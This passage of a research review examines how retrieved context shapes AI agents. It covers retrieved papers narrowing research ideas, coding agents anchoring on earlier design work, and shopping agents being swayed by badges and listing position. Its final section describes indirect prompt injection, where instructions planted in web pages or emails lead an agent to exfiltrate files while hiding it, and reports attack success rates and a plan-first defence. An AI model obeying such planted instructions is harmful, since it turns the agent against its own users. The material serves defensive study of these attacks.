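| No papers | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| Similarity to the topic | 0.230 | 0.328 | 0.261 | 0.400 | 0.278 | 0.364 |
| Most cited | 0.229 | 0.339 | 0.261 | 0.398 | 0.279 | 0.378 |
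| Shared terms and co-citation | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.237 | 0.280 | 0.281 |
| Core paper and its references | 0.215 | 0.342 | 0.239 | 0.391 | 0.266 | 0.371 |
| Citation chains | 0.226 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.359 | 0.276 | 0.332 |

Every same-set figure is 16% to 28% lower than the figure without papers. For Luna and Gemini, pooling the ideas increased variety by 13% to 27% with four of the five methods. For Haiku, the gains were below 9%, and variety fell with citation chains. Pooling made almost no difference in the row for shared terms and co-citation, which looks odd. This would happen if nearly all the pooled ideas came from the same papers, but Wang and colleagues don't explain it, and the open models didn't show this pattern.

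Retrieved papers still narrowed the ideas when models reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched on in the four 2026 open models, ideas generated from the same papers were 17.1% to 24.5% less varied than ideas generated without papers. This comparison uses only each idea's title and core idea, so its distances aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Pooling gave 2.5% to 5.9% more variety with four methods and 6.6% less with citation chains. Reasoning raised the average quality score from 5.71 to 6.04, with gains in all four models, but average variety across all conditions fell from 0.424 to 0.413. Only Gemma improved in both quality and variety.

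### Ideas from agents compared with human papers

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared models' ideas with human research in 155 areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. This comparison can show whether the ideas are varied by the standards of human research, which comparing models only with themselves cannot. In each run, one of five systems generated a research idea from the titles and abstracts of five related papers in one area.

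Tang and Yang combined five idea-generation systems with five language models and obtained 219,655 usable ideas. The simplest system sends a single request to a model. AI Scientist revises its idea over several rounds. ResearchAgent develops a problem, a method and an experiment in turn, scoring its drafts along the way. Agent Laboratory has the model play both a postdoc and a PhD student in a dialogue. Co-Scientist runs a tournament between hypotheses.

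Two measures relate directly to narrowing. Breadth is the average distance between ideas in the same research area, which Tang and Yang compare with the distance between the human starting papers. Distance from the start is how far an idea lies from the centre of its own five starting papers. They compare this with human follow-on papers, which are later papers that cite at least one of the five. The table also shows which systems' detailed descriptions include a literature search.

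| Source of the ideas | Search step described | Breadth | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | no | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | yes | 0.548 | 0.320 |
| Co-Scientist | yes | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| ResearchAgent | no | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | no | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Human papers | – | 0.599 | 0.410 |

Across all systems, breadth was 0.554, 7.5% below the human figure. The gap appeared in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics. GPT-5.4, which ran on a small sample from 2022, had the narrowest ideas of the five models, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers.

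The difference in distance from the starting papers is larger, but the comparison is less fair. A human follow-on paper may cite one of the five papers in passing and draw mainly on dozens of others. The models started with only those five, and their instructions often told them to stay close, so an agent that did was partly following instructions. As Tang and Yang stress, every system's prompt does ask for novelty, but the single request also asks for an idea "grounded in the literature above", and ResearchAgent's prompt tells the model to keep one target paper as the "focal point". A fairer benchmark would give human researchers the same five abstracts and the same instructions.

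The ideas mostly kept the research questions of the five starting papers and changed the methods. A model labelled 10.5% of the ideas as containing a research question absent from those papers, and 90.4% as containing a new method. Ideas in sociology and business had more new questions than those in engineering and the natural sciences.

Tang and Yang also report that the agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the next year's most common keywords, compared with 36.5% for follow-on papers, and that the papers closest to the agents' ideas had fewer citations. The citation result deserves little weight, because when they tested whether the citations of a human paper's closest neighbours predict its own, the correlation was only 0.155.

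They suggest that literature search helps agents move beyond the starting papers, since the single request, which can't search, stayed closest to them. According to the main text, the other four systems could all search, but the detailed description includes a search step only for AI Scientist and Co-Scientist. Agent Laboratory, which moved furthest from the starting papers, worked from those papers and its own dialogue. One of its standing instructions is to make each new output very different from the last, which may explain more of that movement than search does. Agent Laboratory also had the lowest breadth in the table, so its ideas moved away from the starting papers without spreading out from one another.

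### The papers or the model?

Neither experiment can show how much of this concentration comes from the papers and how much from the model. Wang and colleagues tested a condition without papers but had no human ideas for comparison, while Tang and Yang compared against human papers but always gave the agents something to read. The results can't be combined because the two studies use different embedding models and embed different parts of the text.

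Tang and Yang used 11,520 starting sets, an average of about 74 per area, so heavy reuse of one set can't account for the low breadth they found. Blending could account for some of it. An idea that combines five papers lies somewhere between them, so a collection of such ideas will be less spread out than the papers themselves, whether people or models write them. Two ideas from different models in the same area were 0.570 apart on average, still closer than two human papers. This may be because the models share habits learned from similar text, or because they were given the same starting papers and prompts.

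The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence that models have a narrow default. The 2025 models proposed a wider range of ideas when the papers were changed between requests than when the request was repeated without papers. The models could evidently produce these additional ideas but seldom did so without papers. Papers therefore move a model away from its usual ideas and towards a narrow range of ideas related to the papers, so how wide a range the user sees depends on how many different sets of papers the model reads.

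In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, such as getting models to express uncertainty. After they removed near-duplicates, about 5% were left, or some 200 per topic. They describe a prompt containing ten papers drawn at random from the most relevant ones, so the figure doesn't measure how much the model repeats itself without retrieval. The model repeated itself heavily even though the papers varied and the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas to avoid. The prompt also included six worked examples, which may have made the ideas more alike.

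The 5% also has no human benchmark, because no human group wrote 4,000 ideas on the same narrow topics. Experts in the same experiment rated the model's best ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. A model can therefore produce individual ideas that look original but still produce few distinct ones.

### What an average distance can hide

Repetition on this scale would barely change the average distance between ideas, which the newer experiments use. Suppose a list of 4,000 ideas has 200 kinds, with twenty copies of each. Two ideas picked at random are the same kind only about once in 200 times, so the average distance is almost the same as if every idea were different. But a user who reads the whole list sees each kind twenty times.

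Removing duplicates before counting ideas reveals the repetition, but the count depends on the similarity cut-off. Si and colleagues treated ideas as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.8. One of their examples is "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", whose closest neighbour is "Quantum Superposition Prompting". Both methods prompt a model to hold several possible answers at once and derive its uncertainty from them. Their similarity is 0.77, so they count as distinct.

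Vocabulary could also exaggerate both parts of the result by Wang and colleagues. Ideas borrow terms from the abstracts they were written from, which can make ideas from the same abstracts look more alike and ideas from different abstracts look less alike, even when the underlying approach is the same. The pattern held separately for titles, motivations, core ideas, approaches and validation plans, but borrowed terms can affect all five. People could check how much of the difference is real by sorting a sample of ideas by approach, without knowing which papers each came from.

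Tang and Yang reduce differences in style by having a model, Gemma 4, restate the question and method of every idea and human paper before they measure distances. This removes much of the formatting. But Gemma 4 also wrote about a quarter of the ideas, and it might restate ideas written by models in more uniform terms than abstracts written by people.

Scores from judge models are even less certain. In a study by Wang and colleagues, three PhD students rated 20 ideas, and their average quality ratings correlated at only 0.31 with the judge's. When three different judge models scored 900 ideas, they agreed moderately on which were better, but their agreement on the scores themselves was only 0.20, where 1 is perfect. A difference of a tenth of a point between two ways of choosing papers therefore means little. The students hardly agreed even with one another on how novel the ideas were compared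 with the wider literature (0.14). The finding that papers change variety more than quality may partly reflect how hard quality is to measure.

### Searching again as the ideas develop

If one set of papers confines a model's ideas, one remedy is to keep searching while the ideas take shape. *FlowPIE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this with patents. The system links patents that cite each other, share technical features or resemble each other in meaning. Starting from the patents closest to the topic, it follows a path through these links and writes an idea from the patents on the path. Another model scores the idea, and the score affects where the system searches next.

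From a patent $s$, the system chooses the neighbour $s'$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s' \mid s) + c\,P(s' \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s' \mid s)}.$$

$Q$ is the average score of earlier ideas that used this link, $N(s)$ counts visits to the patent, $N(s' \mid s)$ counts uses of the link, and $c$ sets the strength of exploration. The second term shrinks each time the system uses a link, which makes the system more likely to try others. However, $P$ rises when a link has led to high scores, so the second term also partly favours paths that have already done well, and the search could still keep returning to early successes.

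Once the system has its first ideas, it combines pairs of them and keeps the higher-scoring results. It also occasionally rewrites an idea using patents from an unconnected part of the network. *FlowPIE* reports more varied ideas than four other systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini. It counts two ideas as similar if their similarity score is above 0.65, which is a stricter test of difference than the 0.8 threshold Si and colleagues used with the same embedding model.

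These comparisons test something different from the experiments on fixed sets. The four rival systems all retrieve papers in their own ways, and none of them works without literature or generates many ideas from one fixed set. The new system also differs from them in its source, its scoring, its rounds of revision and probably the number of model calls. Its greater variety is evidence that the system as a whole works on this measure, but searching again might account for much or very little of the gain.

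A more informative comparison is between the system with and without patents from unconnected parts of the network. Without them, the ideas were less varied, but the average score dropped only from 0.76 to 0.73. This fits the link that Wang and colleagues found between distant sets of papers and varied ideas. It suggests that searching in different areas increases variety, whether or not the search responds to the ideas written so far. Tang and Yang's data on AI Scientist are consistent with this. AI Scientist can search between rounds of revision, but its ideas were almost exactly as concentrated as those from a single request, perhaps because a search based on an existing idea tends to return papers close to it.

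Comparing three versions of one system, each making the same number of model calls, could show whether new papers alone make ideas more varied or whether the papers must be chosen in response to earlier ideas. In the first version, the model would write every idea from the same set of papers. The second would give it a new set for each idea, chosen without regard to earlier ideas. The third would choose each new set based on what the model had already written. If the second and third produced equally varied ideas, a developer could get that variety by drawing new papers for each request, without building a search that responds to earlier ideas.

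## How earlier design work changes the alternatives that coding agents weigh

Coding agents usually start with design notes, old discussions and code in which somebody has already chosen between alternatives. This material could narrow what they consider, as a fixed set of papers narrows a model's research ideas. Vigraham (2026) tested this in *When Context Hurts* by giving teams of agents an earlier team's work on the same problem.

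Each team consisted of five copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, with different personas. They worked in parallel without talking to each other, and a final step combined their work. For each of ten software design tasks, Vigraham listed five to ten known trade-offs, such as whether a cache should limit the number of its entries or their total size. To measure how much of the list each team covered, another copy of Sonnet 4 read the team's deliberations and marked which trade-offs it had discussed.

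For every task, 20 teams worked without a document, and another 20 worked with each of six documents. Five of the documents came from the earlier team: the transcript of its deliberations, a list of the trade-offs it found with options and reasons, a polished design document, a list of the options it rejected, and its finished code. The sixth was an unrelated technical document.

### Opposite effects on two tasks

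One task was to design a rate limiter, which restricts how many requests a client can make in a given time. The task has six known trade-offs, so 20 teams could have discussed 120. Without a document, the teams went straight to the standard design, the token bucket, in which a client receives tokens at a steady rate and spends one on each request. They discussed four trade-offs, a coverage of 0.033. With the earlier team's transcript, they discussed 71, a coverage of 0.592.

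Another task was to design a Kubernetes operator. Kubernetes is a system that runs software across many machines, and an operator is a program that manages one application on it. Twenty teams discussed 76 of a possible 160 trade-offs (0.475) without a document and 41 (0.256) with the transcript.

The table shows how each document changed coverage on these two tasks, and its average effect on all the tasks except the rate limiter.

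| Document | Rate limiter | Kubernetes operator | Average of the nine tasks other than the rate limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | +0.558 | −0.219 | −0.115 |
| Finished code | +0.333 | −0.150 | −0.078 |
| Design document | +0.158 | −0.150 | −0.073 |
| List of trade-offs | +0.175 | −0.119 | −0.003 |
| List of rejected options | +0.667 | −0.044 | +0.003 |
| Unrelated document | +0.358 | −0.006 | +0.020 |

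Finished code may narrow a discussion because it settles design questions that the next team would otherwise have to ask. A team that receives a working storage engine can extend it without considering whether another data structure would be better. A list of rejected options leaves the choice open and includes some of the possibilities. If a team reads that its predecessors rejected counting requests in fixed time windows, it learns that there is more than one way to count them.

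The transcript doesn't fit this explanation well, because it lowered coverage more than the code did despite containing the earlier team's alternatives and arguments. Vigraham nonetheless calls code the strongest anchor, and suggests that a transcript ties agents to the way the earlier team framed its debate. The second team may instead have seen no reason to repeat a discussion it had just read. Coverage counts only what the second team discusses, so a team that knew all the alternatives and accepted the earlier team's reasons would score poorly, even though that could be a sensible way to use the transcript. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing a requirement so that the earlier team's choice no longer worked, then checking whether the second team still adopted it.

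For the rate limiter, the unrelated document raised coverage by 0.358 even though it contained nothing about rate limiters. Compared with that document, the transcript raised coverage by a further 0.200 and the list of rejected options by 0.309. The finished code made almost no difference, and coverage was 0.200 lower with the design document and 0.183 lower with the list of trade-offs. So only two documents widened the discussion more than the unrelated one, although all six seem to widen it when compared with no document. Vigraham doesn't report matching the documents for length, so differences in length could explain some of these results.

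A change in the scoring makes this task's results harder to interpret. Vigraham adjusted the trade-off labels for the rate limiter because they didn't match the words the agents used. He mentions no such adjustment for any other task and doesn't say whether every run was rescored with the new labels. If the runs without a document kept their old scores, their coverage would be too low and every document would appear to help.

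### Can coverage without a document predict the effect?

Vigraham argues that context widens the discussion when agents would otherwise settle on a standard solution, and narrows it when they would explore anyway. The evidence is that, across the ten tasks, coverage without a document correlated at −0.82 with the largest increase that any of the six documents produced, and at −0.83 with the transcript's effect. Vigraham therefore recommends running one trial without context to find out whether documents will help or hurt.

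The correlation of −0.82 is weak evidence about the direction of the effect, because the best of six documents raised coverage on eight of the ten tasks and left it almost unchanged on the other two. The correlation for the transcript is more relevant, but the baseline is part of both quantities being correlated, because the effect is coverage with a transcript minus the baseline. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level and the Modulatory Effects of Brain Stimulation*, a paper on the same problem in another field, calls this mathematical coupling.

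Let $x$ be a task's baseline, $y$ its coverage with a transcript and $\delta = y - x$ the effect. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $x$ and $y$, and $k$ is the standard deviation of $y$ divided by that of $x$, then

$$\mathrm{cor}(x,\delta) = \frac{k\rho - 1}{\sqrt{1+k^2-2k\rho}}.$$

*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a paper on recovery after illness, uses this formula to show how misleading such correlations can be. If $x$ and $y$ are unrelated and equally spread out, the formula gives $-1/\sqrt2$, or about −0.71. In Vigraham's data, $k$ is about 0.94, so unrelated scores would give −0.73. Most of the −0.83 could therefore appear even if a task's coverage without a transcript were unrelated to its coverage with one.

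Random error in the baseline adds to the problem, because a baseline that is too high by chance makes the effect look too low by the same amount. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best in patients with very high initial readings, but the pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis.

Vigraham's repeat of one task, an LRU cache that discards the entries unused for longest, shows how this happens. In the first round, coverage was 0.540 without a document and 0.480 with a transcript, so the transcript seemed to lower it by 0.060. In the second round, the figures were 0.440 and 0.470, so the transcript seemed to raise it by 0.030. The effect changed sign because coverage without a document fell by 0.100, while coverage with the transcript fell by only 0.010.

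The correlation also depends almost entirely on the rate limiter, whose baseline of 0.033 is far below the next lowest, 0.281. Recalculating without that task gives much weaker correlations:

| Effect correlated with the baseline | All ten tasks | Without the rate limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | −0.83 | −0.29 |
| Best document for each task | −0.82 | −0.23 |
| Average of all six documents | −0.84 | −0.37 |

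With nine tasks, a correlation of −0.29 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.5, so it doesn't rule out a real relationship. For the best document, Vigraham also reports a rank correlation of −0.62, which would be less sensitive to one extreme task, but ranking the values in the paper's table gives about −0.36.

The results for the nine tasks fit just as well with the simpler explanation that a transcript lowered coverage by the same 0.115 on all of them. The reported effect sizes imply that each task's transcript effect has a standard error of about 0.056. The nine effects have a standard deviation of 0.051, so chance alone could explain why they differ.

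The average reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 54 comparisons between a document and no document on these nine tasks, 11 showed a statistically significant fall in coverage and only one showed a significant rise. But Vigraham describes a single earlier team for each task, so some of the effects may come from what those particular teams wrote.

The ten tasks therefore give fairly good evidence that transcripts and finished code reduce discussion of alternatives on many design tasks. The evidence that documents widen discussion when agents have a strong default comes from one task with adjusted labels. Several more tasks with a baseline near zero would test the rule properly. Even if the rule is correct, one trial is a poor way to apply it, because a single run's coverage typically differs from its task's average by almost 0.2.

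### Pushing agents towards a standard solution

If documents help by moving agents away from a default design, they should also help when researchers create the default. Vigraham tested this on the LRU cache and a distributed scheduler, which assigns jobs to many machines. In the mild version of the prompt, Vigraham mentioned that most schedulers use a central coordinator. In the strong version, he told the agents to follow that pattern, and in the extreme version, he gave them code to extend.

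| Pressure in the prompt | Scheduler: baseline | Scheduler: average effect of documents | LRU cache: baseline | LRU cache: average effect of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | −0.058 | 0.440 | +0.042 |
| Mild | 0.195 | +0.008 | 0.420 | 0.000 |
| Strong | 0.125 | +0.008 | 0.370 | +0.018 |
| Extreme | 0.105 | −0.027 | 0.440 | −0.102 |

The prompts cut coverage on the scheduler by more than half, as intended, but the documents didn't restore it. At the lowest baseline, the list of rejected options lowered coverage by 0.025, whereas on the rate limiter it raised coverage by 0.667. Across all eight combinations of task and pressure, the correlation between the baseline and the documents' average effect was near zero (−0.067).

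Vigraham concludes that there are two kinds of convergence. In the first, a model builds a token bucket out of habit and can abandon it when a document mentions alternatives. In the second, a model has been told to use a central coordinator and treats the choice as settled. This distinction is plausible, and the second response is sensible because a team told to "Follow this pattern" has no reason to debate other patterns, regardless of what a previous team rejected.

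But the result doesn't confirm the first half of the explanation. The prompts replaced a habit with an instruction, so the experiment didn't test whether documents change habits. The mild prompt comes closest to testing this, since it only describes common practice, and the documents had almost no effect with that prompt either. The results would also fit if the rate limiter were an unusual task and the baseline didn't generally predict the effect.

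On the LRU cache, the documents' average effect differed by 0.144 between the first and last prompts, although the baselines were identical. Vigraham takes this to mean that a prescriptive prompt changes how agents respond to further context. But all the effects at one level of pressure share the same baseline, so a baseline that was high or low by chance would shift them all together.

### When existing code becomes the default

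Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, tested habits more directly, with newer models and a simpler outcome. They asked four agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, to add an endpoint (an address at which a web service answers one kind of request) to a small task-management service. The new endpoint had to return a single task, and the agent had to make one of six implementation choices, such as whether to return a task's identifier as the number 1 or the text "1". Hidden tests accepted both options for every choice.

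When the service had no existing endpoints to imitate, all four agents preferred the same option for each choice, and they picked it in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing endpoints used the other option, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs.

Repeated runs already produced almost nothing but the default, so the code replaced one near-certain choice with another rather than narrowing the agents' choices. Inconsistent code led to more variety. When two of the three task endpoints used text identifiers and the rest of the service used numbers, Opus chose text in 9 of 15 runs. These counts cover final choices, and an agent can consider an alternative without adopting it. Zhu and colleagues examined 45 runs in which Sonnet saw text identifiers only in the project endpoints, another part of the service. Sonnet discussed the conflicting formats in 22 of those runs but always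 followed the task endpoints.

These agents were instructed to follow the code's conventions, but they did much the same without that guidance in four open-source projects. When choosing how to report errors, they matched the nearby code in all 945 working implementations that Zhu and colleagues could classify. When choosing the response format, they matched it in 355 of 417.

The agents usually followed the code for tasks over similar code for projects. When the three endpoints for tasks used one option and three similar endpoints for projects used the other, agents adopted the tasks' version in 347 of 360 runs. With the roles reversed, they adopted the projects' version in 13. It also mattered which task endpoints used an option. GPT-6 Sol returned text identifiers in none of 15 runs when the endpoints for creating and updating tasks did so, but in all 15 when the endpoints for updating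 and listing tasks did. This may be reasonable, because listing tasks means fetching and returning them, which is closer to the new endpoint's job than creating or updating them. Zhu and colleagues don't test this explanation.

A written rule that named the desired option and gave it priority over existing code got agents to depart from that code in 59 of 60 runs. A code snippet in the task description that showed the option without explaining its priority did so in 38. Sonnet ignored the snippet in all 15 runs on identifiers. The snippet alone doesn't show whether it is meant to replace the examples in the existing code, so a developer who wants a new design should state that it takes priority.

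Getting an agent to read more code may not produce more varied solutions. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compared search tools for coding agents that attempted the same problems repeatedly. One tool, NLSearch, increased the variety of files that agents read across attempts for all three models tested, but its effect on the variety of the final code changes was smaller and less consistent. A software fault may have only one sensible repair, which could limit that variety. The extra reading included more of the highly relevant files, so it could be useful even when agents reach the same solution.

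### Do fewer alternatives mean worse results?

Vigraham measured discussion, not design quality, so a fall in coverage doesn't show that a team built something worse. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, both options worked, and following the existing code kept the service consistent. Variety should matter more when some options fail and the agent can try several before choosing.

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case with MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine learning competitions. An agent drafts up to five initial solutions, runs the code, and then repairs or improves it. Its medal rate is the share of attempts that would have earned a medal in the original competition.

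They measured variety from the kinds of model the agent planned to train in its initial drafts. If $p_i$ is the share of drafts that use kind $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is zero if all the drafts use the same kind and about 2.3 if five drafts use five different kinds. Across agents built on six language models, in about 11,000 trajectories, entropy had a correlation of 0.57 with the medal rate.

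That correlation doesn't show that variety helps agents win medals, because a more capable model may both produce more varied ideas and write better code. The agents formed two clusters, with those using o3 and the two gpt-oss models scoring higher on both measures than those using the other three models. The entropy measure also pools drafts from different competitions, so an agent that always used one method for images and another for tables would score as somewhat varied even if it never considered two methods for the same problem. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore also counted the kinds of model that each agent proposed in its initial drafts for each task, and agents that proposed more kinds tended to win more medals.

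Their controlled experiment is better evidence. Using DeepSeek-R1 on 22 of the competitions, with ten runs of each, they compared ordinary agents with agents told to propose similar ideas. Both could see descriptions of their earlier drafts, but the ordinary agents were told to propose something different each time. Asking for similar ideas lowered the medal rate by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with another.

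About half of that loss came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The low-variety agents kept trying to use the T5 model, failed to get it working, and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. The share of attempts that produced any valid entry fell from 98% to 92% with one search method and 90% with the other.

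Simple arithmetic shows why variety protects against this kind of failure. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of being unable to implement any given approach. If it tries five approaches whose difficulties are unrelated, the chance that all of them fail is

$$0.4^5 \approx 0.01.$$

If an agent tries five versions of one approach that share the same obstacle, the chance is still 40%. This advantage depends on running the options and keeping what works. An agent that must pick one design without testing it benefits only if discussing the alternatives improves its choice. The advantage may also shrink as agents become better programmers, although Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to remain useful for exploring possible solutions.

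The experiment changed more than variety. Only the ordinary agents were asked for a simple first idea, two moderately complex ones and two advanced ones, so some of the drop in medals could come from the low-variety agents having fewer ambitious ideas. In a separate test, the researchers varied the model's temperature and found no effect on the medal rate. They suspect that temperature also affects other abilities, such as implementation, so this test doesn't isolate variety either.

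*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) shows a similar association in agents that develop trading signals over several rounds, starting from a written report. Across 28 runs, the similarity of the ideas within a round had a rank correlation of −0.43 with the final score, so runs with more varied ideas tended to do better. But the two GPT models had both more varied ideas and more accepted signals than the other two models, so this could again reflect differences between models. The benchmark also rewards variety by design, because it rejects signals that are too similar to those already accepted. In one run, varied tests helped an agent question its source. The report stressed that a signal needed a surge in trading volume, but the agent removed the signal's conditions one at a time and found that it could drop the volume condition.

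If variety helps, developers might keep earlier work from dominating an agent's context. In *SwarmResearch*, Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent directs many others. Some of these start with an empty conversation history so that earlier attempts don't tie them to one approach. The directing agent sees summaries of everything tried so far. If new agents repeat old ideas, it can send them a summary of those ideas and ask for something else. Virk and colleagues also found it helped to stop the directing agent from prescribing specific ideas, because it could get stuck on one family of solutions itself.

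The system beat an evolutionary search method on 13 of 15 optimization tasks and matched it on one. It beat CORAL, in which agents share a memory of what has worked, on ten tasks and matched it on two. Virk and colleagues ran each method only once per task, and some of the differences were small. The system also keeps several versions of the program and chooses which to develop further, so its results don't show how much the fresh contexts contributed. Researchers could measure that by giving the new agents an empty history, the full record of earlier attempts, or only a list of ideas to avoid, while keeping everything else the same.

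## Retrieved text that carries instructions or serves its author's interest

Design notes and existing code are usually written by people who want the same result as the agent's user. Whoever wrote a web page, an email or a product listing may want something else, and may have written it for an agent to read.

The most overt way to misuse retrieved text is indirect prompt injection, which plants a request in the text and works if the agent treats that request as part of its job. The agent then pursues a new goal, such as sending a private file to a stranger. It may also finish the user's task, so that nothing looks wrong. A false article can lead the agent to a wrong answer, but the agent is still working on the user's question.

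Role markers and training to give tool text the lowest priority make a model less likely to obey instructions in that text, but they don't rule it out. The model also can't ignore every instruction that arrives through tools, because someone who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the steps in the program's README file. The agent has to judge which instructions belong to the user's task, and an attacker can write instructions that seem to belong to it.

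### How often injections succeed

Attack success rates depend heavily on what counts as a success and how many attempts the attacker gets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition organised with AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and could see the agent's whole conversation. An attempt counted only if the agent took a harmful action and also met a test of concealment. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

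An attacker who fails can try again. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 64 would work is

$$1-0.995^{64} \approx 0.27.$$

Real attackers can do better than repeating the same text, because they can revise it after seeing how the agent responds. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures how much this helps on 1,024 tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded, for four of the seven agents tested. The last two columns separate attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from attacks that had to change something in the application the agent was using.

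| Model | Original text | After revision | After revision: change the answer | After revision: change the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 would have ranked as the safest of these models in a test with fixed texts, though Sonnet 5 resisted revised attacks much better. The overall rates also depend on the mix of goals, since about 70% of the tasks only required a changed answer. These rates can't be compared with the competition's figures, which are based on single attempts and count only harmful actions as successes.

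*INFUSE* (2026) reports an average closer to the middle, with 19.6% of attacked runs compromised according to a judge model and 15.4% according to automatic checks. Injections also made agents complete fewer of their assigned tasks. According to the judge, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% without an attack and 62.6% with one. Some of that drop presumably comes from runs in which the agent did the attacker's task instead, so the drop doesn't measure how much an injection distracts an agent that refuses to follow it.

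### Fixing the plan before reading

Since training leaves some risk, developers can also put limits in the program around the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this, though its attacks came directly from the user and not from retrieved pages. The strongest defences that relied on the model failed after 247 to 277 rounds, while a filter on the model's output let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But a filter suits a narrow rule, such as never revealing a password, and can't easily check whether an agent's next action still serves its user.

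One design avoids that judgment by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a hotel's latest reviews and email the summary to a colleague. A planning model receives only this request and writes three steps: fetch the reviews, summarise them, and send the summary to the colleague. A program then carries out the steps in order. The model that reads the reviews has no tools, so an instruction in a review to send a different email can't add a step or change the recipient.

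The review can still corrupt the summary, so a fixed plan protects against unwanted actions much better than against false answers, and answers were the easier target in *BrowseSafe++*. A fixed plan also protects less if it takes a sensitive value from untrusted text. If the user had asked the agent to write to whatever address the hotel's page gives, whoever controls the page would choose the recipient.

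The main drawback of a fixed plan is that useful findings can't change it either. An agent with a fixed plan can search for a governor's name and then for that person's party, because the planner can leave a blank for the name. But if an agent trying to speed up a web service plans to read the caching notes and adjust the cache, and then finds a database software fault described in the notes, it has no step for investigating the fault. The planner could include a branch for database faults only if it anticipated them.

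Planning first usually reduced accuracy only slightly on the well-defined questions that Otani and colleagues used, but the loss is likely to be larger in open-ended research. The agent could ask the user to approve each change of plan, which keeps some flexibility but takes up the user's time. If the model that read the page approves the changes instead, an attacker can again influence what the agent does.

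### Listings, badges and sales talk

A fixed plan does not stop a seller from swaying the agent with an attractive product description. The user asked the agent to read the listings and choose among them, and the description contains no command to block.

In 2025, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had three models shop on an imitation store page. The page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to choose one for a typical buyer. Across eight kinds of product, the researchers randomised the positions and badges and made random changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then estimated a score for each product, from which its chance of selection follows. If a product has a chance $p$ and some change adds $\beta$ to its score, its new chance is

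$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\beta}}.$$

The table applies this to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

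The same model expresses a badge's effect as a price. For Gemini, the "Overall Pick" badge has $\beta = 1.897$, and the coefficient on the logarithm of price is $-2.190$. The badge therefore offsets a price

$$e^{1.897/2.190} \approx 2.38$$

times as high, an increase of 138%. The figures for Claude and GPT-4.1 are 92% and 65%. These large increases are extrapolations, because Allouah and colleagues kept their price changes small enough not to transform the choice.

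An agent should prefer a better-rated product, and a store's endorsement may carry information about quality. But the badges and positions here were random, and even a ranking by quality would not justify different models favouring different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude the two in the middle, and Gemini the two on the right. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the final version favoured the top, so a seller could lose customers after a model update even if the page stayed the same.

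Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared 17 models with people who chose between the same pairs of products. For people, viewing order changed the chance of choosing a product by 4 percentage points, a better rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4 and a persuasive sentence by 9.9. Some effects on agents exceeded 90 points. A large effect isn't always a bias. Ratings would have a huge effect on a shopper who always took the better-rated of two otherwise similar products, but that shopper would be choosing well. It would be much harder to defend an equally large effect of viewing order.

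Choice rates also have a ceiling, because two sentences that each win nearly every time look equally strong. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, got round this by raising the price of the product with the sentence until agents chose it only half the time. If $S(g)$ is the share of agents that choose it at a price premium of $g$, the sentence is worth

$$g^{*}=\inf\{\,g : S(g)\le \tfrac12\,\}.$$

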